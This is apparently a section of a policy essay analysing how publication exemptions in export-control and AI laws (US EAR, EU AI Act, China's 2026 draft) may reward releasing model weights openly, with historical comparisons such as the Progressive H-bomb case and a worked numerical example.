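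### What a frontier developer should ask before release

A developer should first ask whether it would still publish the model if publishing and limited sharing carried the same legal burden. If not, it is publishing because of the exemption, and it should weigh the burden of applying for a license against the harm the model could do. An application takes time and money and may fail, but the developer can then try again or change its plans. It cannot recall, repair or switch off a model that other people have downloaded. Before publishing, the developer should therefore finish any testing that might change its mind.

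A developer should also check that its planned release would qualify for the exemption. The American test requires that recipients be free to pass the material on, and some "open" licenses restrict this. Meinhardt and colleagues note that the license for DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, limited redistribution. A developer using similar terms could give up control of its weights and still have them subject to the EAR.

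A release that qualifies for a publication exemption is exempt only from export controls. The Linux Foundation warns that many US sanctions apply whether or not software is public, and that people can violate them without knowing the rules. A developer may still need legal advice before working with a sanctioned organization on a published model.

A developer that publishes a model may still have to pay for harm the model causes. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats AI systems as products and can hold developers liable as manufacturers. EU countries have until December 9, 2026, to write it into national law. The directive has its own exemption for free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that gives away weights to attract customers for other services may not qualify. American developers may also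 face lawsuits and state reporting rules.

If the developer mainly wants outside testing, it should ask whether a small group of researchers could do it under a license. If it wants wide adoption, a hosted service or a weaker open model might be adopted widely enough. Full publication makes the most sense when its benefits depend on everyone having the weights and the developer would accept the risks even if publishing brought no legal advantage.

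### Data that would settle the question

The most direct evidence would come from inside companies. Researchers would need to know when a developer decided to publish, what its lawyers had told it about licensing, and what it planned to do if the exemption disappeared. A memo recommending publication to avoid a license would be strong evidence, particularly if the company had previously planned a closed release or a private partnership. Researchers would also need cases in which a company received the same advice but kept its model closed.

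Release counts alone could be misleading. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that the number of open-weight models has grown faster than the number of closed ones since 2023, so a new exemption could seem to have caused an increase that was already under way. Other factors also affect when models are released. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes delays in the release of Z.ai's GLM-5.5 to new limits on overseas computing and to American companies' efforts to stop rivals from training on their models' answers.

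A better test would compare similar models on either side of a legal threshold, before and after a rule took effect. China's draft could allow this comparison because it would restrict models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Suppose the share of models released openly rose from 50% to 70% just above the threshold, and from 50% to 60% just below it. The general trend would explain ten points of the rise above the threshold, and the rule might explain the other ten. Researchers would have to check that developers had not trained smaller models to stay below the threshold, and that release rates in the two groups had been following the same trend before the rule.

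The draft would not require permission for hosted access, so any effect should appear mainly among companies that want to license weights privately or install models on foreign customers' computers. If companies that sell only hosted access changed their releases just as much, the permission requirement would probably not be the cause.

There are almost no cases to compare yet. Two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, completed the interim registration within days. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes a state-linked account as saying companies can carry on "as usual." Very few models are likely to fall near the threshold in any year. If there were ten, a single company's decision would change the result by ten percentage points.

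Researchers would also need records that governments and companies rarely publish, including license applications, waiting times, refusals, and abandoned private partnerships. Without records of the abandoned partnerships, they could count published models but not the ones that developers would have shared more carefully.

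## How an exemption can be written without rewarding release

Lawmakers have to write these rules without good data on how developers respond to them, but they can compare what each existing rule requires of someone who publishes and someone who shares privately. To stop rewarding release, they can reduce the requirements for private sharing, add requirements for publication, or apply the requirements before the developer chooses between the two.

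### The eight cases side by side

The last column shows whether one party's publication lifts controls on material that somebody else holds.

| Rule | Does publishing need advance approval? | Is limited sharing harder than publishing? | Does one release free others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption source code (US, today) | No, though some code requires a notice | Yes, slightly | Yes, for the same code |
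| University research (US) | No | Yes, if the researchers promise to withhold results | Yes, for the same information |
| Bird flu papers (Netherlands, 2012) | Yes | No | Yes, for the same information |
| Software exploits (US, since 2022) | No | Not for reports to people who can fix the flaw, but sometimes for other exchanges | Yes, for the same material |
| Gun files (US, since 2021) | Yes, with a policy of denial | No | No |
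| AI model weights (US, 2025, now repealed) | No | Yes, unless an exception applied | Yes, including some closed models trained with less computation |
| Closed AI models (US, 2026) | No, as officials first presented the August framework | Yes | Yes, for the same weights |
| AI technology (China, 2026 draft) | Yes, but approval is automatic | Yes, for most private licensing | Yes, for the same technology, and a better model can push a rival out of the top ten |

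Only the Dutch license and the American rule on gun files remove the reward for publishing, and both do it by requiring permission to publish. China's draft also requires permission, but publishing would remain easier than a private sale because approval would be automatic.

Most of these exemptions cover only what someone has published. The 2025 rule on AI weights also exempted unpublished models below a floating threshold, which rose when someone published a more powerful model. A drafter can avoid this by limiting the exemption to the published file, but some companies would then need licenses for models worse than ones anybody can download. An agency could reduce that problem by reviewing the control threshold every year, so that officials rather than competitors decide when controls end.

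### Exempting private sharing with vetted recipients

The simplest change would keep the publication exemption as it is and add another for sharing with vetted recipients. The American exemption for vulnerability disclosure already permits this kind of sharing for one purpose. A broader version could cover any recipient who agrees to store the material securely, use it for a stated purpose, keep it from others and report leaks. Material shared under a confidentiality agreement stays subject to export controls under the general EAR test, whereas the new exemption would require such an agreement.

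This would remove the penalty on limited sharing but only part of the reward for publishing, because a company that wants thousands of foreign customers would still have to release the material to everyone to escape the rules.

The main difficulty is vetting, which was also one of the obstacles to sharing the bird flu papers privately in 2012. If developers do the vetting, a company might call its paying customers "testers" to qualify for the exemption. If an agency does it, vetting may become as slow as the licensing process it was supposed to replace.

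Leaks are another weakness, and the risk grows with the number of recipients. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 laboratories receive a file and each independently has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 33%. The exemption should therefore probably limit the number of recipients.

### Withdrawing the exemption from ready-to-use files

Section 734.7(c) denies the publication exemption to files that a machine can turn directly into a gun. A drafter could treat other ready-to-use files the same way and keep the exemption for papers, books and general explanations. Publishing a ready-to-use file would then not lift the controls on it, either for the publisher or for anyone else with a copy.

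This works best for a file with one dangerous use. A gun file is used to make a gun, but an AI model can translate contracts as well as write attack code. Its weights are ready to use in much the same sense, since a person needs only ordinary software and enough computing power to run them. A rule that covered all powerful weights would therefore restrict a lot of harmless activity. A rule limited to models specially trained for a listed purpose, such as producing malware, would be easier to defend, but it would miss general models with the same ability.

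A developer could also avoid the control by publishing an unfinished model with instructions for completing it. BIS addressed the same problem for gun files by covering those that need only "minimal" further input. For AI, the drafter would have to decide how much extra training is minimal, and the answer would change as training became cheaper.

### Ending the exemption above a risk threshold

The EU's AI Act has an exemption for open-source models that stops applying when the risk becomes high. The act imposes duties on providers, the companies that develop general-purpose models (those that can perform many kinds of tasks) and offer them on the EU market, including companies based elsewhere. It is not an export-control law and does not require a license to release a model.

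Article 53 gives every provider four main duties:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities;
- give information to companies that build the model into their own products;
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, the first two duties do not apply if the provider releases the model under a free and open-source license and publishes its weights, design and instructions for use. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that a foreign provider of such a model doesn't have to appoint a representative in the EU. The Commission reasons that open models already provide transparency. But publishing weights reveals little about the training data, so the other two duties remain. This is a sensible way to write an exemption, because it removes only duties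 that a developer already partly meets by publishing the model.

The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk," meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, the Commission presumes that a model qualifies if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a tenth of the figure in the 2025 American rule. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold may argue that the model is not that capable, but releasing it openly does not help the provider's case.

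artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* also requires providers of these models to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to reduce any systemic risks they find. Providers must report serious incidents and protect the models and the computers that hold them from attack.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines on how it interprets the exemption are not binding, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them. To qualify, a license must let anyone obtain, use, change and pass on the model without paying, so a research-only license does not qualify. Below the threshold, a developer who limits its model to researchers out of caution must therefore still do paperwork that a fully open release would avoid. This penalty on limited sharing is small, since the paperwork is far less of a burden than an export license.

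Under the guidelines, a company that adapts someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. This spares most small developers. But as with the extra-training limit in the 2025 American rule, someone could add a dangerous skill with much less computation.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, which may be before training ends. *Recital 112*, an explanatory passage of the act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, states that this notice is especially important for planned open-source releases because compliance may be harder after release.

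The European Commission gained powers to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. It can demand access to a model, require a provider to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, as it explains in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. It can also tell a provider to withdraw or recall a model, but recalling an open-weight model would only stop the provider from offering new copies.

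The act does not require permission to publish, and it removes the reward for publishing the most capable models. But a nonprofit that releases such a model for free has to pay for the same kind of testing as a company that sells access. The nonprofit's duties may even be harder to meet, because it cannot monitor or block the model's users. The threshold could also fail if a developer trains just below it, or if better methods produce dangerous models with fewer operations before the Commission adjusts the number.

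### Imposing duties before the choice between open and closed

Another approach is to attach duties to training or testing a model, whatever the developer later does with it. American funding rules for pathogen research and the EU's early notice requirement work somewhat like this. MacCarthy's case for reviewing open and closed models alike supports this approach for AI.

A rule might require every developer of a model above a certain size to test it for specified dangers before giving anyone outside the company access. The requirement would apply whether the developer planned to publish the weights, share them with ten laboratories or sell access. Promising to publish would not exempt a company from the test, though it might have under the White House framework of August 2026.

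The rule would burden some developers who never release anything. A fixed testing cost would also be harder for a small laboratory to afford than for a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training. Export law is a poor basis for the rule because it governs transfers to foreign places and people. Congress would probably have to pass a new statute to cover a company that trains a model in Virginia and shows it only to Americans.

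Tests can miss abilities that users discover later or that other developers add through further training. A developer could also move its training to a country without the rule. The hardest question is what should happen when a model fails the test. If the developer may publish it anyway, the test only provides information about the danger. If the government can stop the release, the rule in effect requires permission to publish, at least for models that fail.

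### Nuclear secrecy and the Progressive case

American law already requires advance approval to publish one kind of technical information. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines "Restricted Data" as all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, along with some data on nuclear materials, unless the government has declassified it. People often call this information "born classified," because even a private citizen's own work can be secret from the moment it exists. Goodale (1979), in *‘Born Classified’*, explained that under this theory the government doesn't have to show that anyone classified the information or leaked it.

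The act forbids anyone to share this data with any person if they have reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The ban covers a magazine article as well as a letter to one colleague, so publishing the data does not avoid it.

In 1979 the government used the act against *The Progressive*, a political magazine. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article describing how a hydrogen bomb works, using information he said was all already public. On February 27 the managing editor, Samuel Day, sent a copy to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details. The department replied that parts of the article were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, and the government sued. If Day had printed the article without asking, the government might have prosecuted him, but it would have been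 too late to stop publication.

Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked the article on March 9 and issued a longer-lasting injunction on March 26. He conceded in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement. But he found that the article contained vital concepts that were not public, and that it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. Only five countries had hydrogen bombs at the time.

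The magazine relied on the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren answered that the newspapers' material was historical, that the government had shown little danger from it, and that no specific statute had applied. He also said that wrongly blocking the article would seriously infringe freedom of the press, but that wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all." The Fifth Circuit later made a similar comparison in a case about gun files.

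Warren was reluctant to decide the case and suggested mediation, an idea from the Federation of American Scientists. The federation had warned that other technologies would cause similar disputes, and gave the example of recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms.

The magazine then found that two government reports containing the bomb's key concepts had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for several years. Officials had declassified them by mistake. In June, Warren ruled that this error had not put the reports in the public domain and kept the injunction. He also dismissed newspaper and magazine articles on the subject as too speculative to reveal the secret. The general EAR test, by contrast, would normally treat documents in a library open to the public as published.

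In September, the government gave up its effort to stop the magazine, a day after another Madison newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter on the subject (Babcock and O'Toole, 1979, *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*). The Justice Department was still considering whether to prosecute anyone for disclosing the bomb's concepts. According to *The H-Bomb Case*, the court orders had kept the article out of print for six months and nineteen days.

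Advance approval therefore removed the legal reward for publishing, but it lasted only until one newspaper published without it. It may still have caused a delay, which Warren thought could matter a great deal with weapons of this kind. Secrecy also suits nuclear weapons better than AI. Governments did most of the weapons research, and a country that learns the design still needs scarce materials and a large industry. Private companies in several countries develop AI models, and anyone with enough computers can run a finished one.

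### The constitutional limit and the dispute over weights

American courts start from a strong presumption against prior restraint. Warren relied on a narrow exception that the Supreme Court described in 1931, for matters such as wartime troop movements. His ruling is the closest precedent for a ban on publishing dangerous technical information, but it is weak because it came from a trial court and the case ended before any higher court reviewed it.

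The presumption can protect AI weights only if weights are speech. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that they generally are not. The encryption rulings protected source code because programmers read it to learn one another's ideas. Weights are billions of numbers whose main purpose is to make a machine do something, and even an expert cannot understand them without running the model or analyzing it with a computer.

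Rozenshtein also rejects the idea that something is speech just because people can learn from it. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who pointed out that handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that doesn't make the padlock speech.

He allows some exceptions. A ban on weights might violate users' rights if it kept them from using AI models at all, just as a ban on video games would violate players' rights. He thinks this rarely matters because most people use models through the cloud. That answer became less convincing in June 2026, when the government cut off a hosted model as well. He also accepts that someone might distribute weights as a protest, but says the government could still restrict this for an important reason unrelated to the message.

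In the main reply, *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, Paradis (2024) treats a language model's weights as data, not instructions. The data represent a huge collection of human speech whose contents people choose. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a company's choices in compiling other people's speech can be protected even when algorithms carry them out. Paradis concludes that laws restricting language models should face strict scrutiny, meaning the government must have a compelling reason and restrict no more than necessary.

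Paradis doesn't think it matters that people cannot read weights, since they cannot read the marks on a compact disc either, and the music on it is still protected. He also argues that weights can carry a point of view, because a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC. His argument covers only language models, and he assumes that a protein-folding model would get the same protection as other scientific data.

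The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) told the government that the First Amendment limits its power to restrict open models. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, argues that Americans have a right to receive what models produce, and that developers' choices of training data and guardrails are protected editorial decisions. By contrast, Rozenshtein and two colleagues called the free-speech case against a proposed California safety law "quite weak" in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*.

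Rozenshtein is more convincing about the encryption cases, which depended on people reading code. Paradis is right that unreadable data can still be speech, but model weights differ from the music he compares them with. A compact disc holds particular songs, so banning the disc bans the songs, whereas the government could restrict a model because it helps people make viruses, without objecting to any opinion it expresses. A court might therefore accept that weights have some protection and still apply a more lenient test. The Second Circuit did this in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), treating a program for unlocking DVDs as speech but upholding an order against distributing it.

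A drafter should not count on that outcome. If a law requires permission to publish weights, it should state narrow grounds for refusal, set a short deadline and give the developer quick access to a court. The judges who ruled for Daniel Bernstein in 1999 objected that the encryption rules lacked such safeguards. Rules on training and testing would not directly ban publication, but Barthold and Paradis would probably challenge some of these too, because they think the First Amendment protects developers' choices in building a model. An exemption for vetted sharing is the safest option because it only lifts a restriction.

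### Whether controls can still work after release

Any rule that keeps published material under control can be criticized as futile. The reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, argues that a US ban on published weights would stop only law-abiding Americans. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean 2025) likewise argues that many controls on AI software would be ineffective. Futility also matters legally, because the Export Control Reform Act requires officials who control an emerging technology to consider its development abroad, the control's effect on its development in the United States, and whether the control would limit its spread.

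MacCarthy replies that people need somewhere to get a model and somewhere to run it. Most download weights from platforms such as Hugging Face or rent computers from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. A ban would push a dangerous model underground, where ordinary companies would not want it. Governments outlaw guns and child sexual abuse material even though some criminals still obtain them.

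This argument is stronger for large AI models than for gun files, which anyone can store on a phone. A model the size of GLM-5.2, with 753 billion weights, takes up about 753 gigabytes at one byte per weight. That is far more than an ordinary home computer can hold in memory, so many users would need a cloud provider.

Still, a ban would deter casual users much more than a determined group that owns servers. People can also compress models or use smaller ones. A cloud company would have to identify each customer's model, which would raise privacy objections and be difficult if the customer had altered it. Removing weights from a platform would restrict their publication, so the free-speech dispute would apply here too.

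MacCarthy accepts that the larger gap is abroad, where American law has little reach, and he wants the United States and China to cooperate on the most serious risks. Without that cooperation, a ban on American platforms could slow the spread of a model but probably not stop it. BIS could amend its own regulations to bring published weights back under export control, as it did for gun files, but banning Americans from downloading or running a model at home would probably need a new statute.

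### One frontier model under two designs

Suppose a company has trained a frontier model, Juniper, with 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The company can sell access over the internet, give the weights to 40 vetted hospitals and laboratories, or publish them. A law imposes testing, reporting and security duties that cost 20, but exempts published models.

One reform would also exempt sharing with vetted recipients, leaving only a vetting cost of 2. The other would follow the EU and end the exemption for published models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The table uses invented figures to show what the company would gain from each choice after legal costs.

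| | Hosted service | Vetted sharing | Publishing | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 100 | 90 | 85 | Hosted service |
| Duties, with published models exempt | 80 | 70 | 85 | Publishing |
| Vetted sharing also exempt | 80 | 88 | 85 | Vetted sharing |
| No exemption above the threshold | 80 | 70 | 65 | Hosted service |

Both reforms stop the company from publishing just to avoid the duties. The exemption for vetted sharing also makes that option more attractive relative to the hosted service than it would otherwise be. The threshold places the same burden on every option, so the company makes the choice it would have made without the law. If the drafter set the threshold at 10²⁶, Juniper would fall below it and the company would still publish.

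The results also depend on how much the company wants to publish. If publishing were worth 95 before legal costs, the company would still publish with only the exemption for vetted sharing, because vetted sharing would bring in 88. With only the threshold, it would choose the hosted service, which would bring in 80, over publishing, which would bring in 75. If publishing were worth 105, neither reform alone would change the company's decision, though the threshold would require it to test Juniper first. With both reforms, publishing would bring in 85 and vetted sharing 88, so the company would share the weights only with the hospitals and laboratories.
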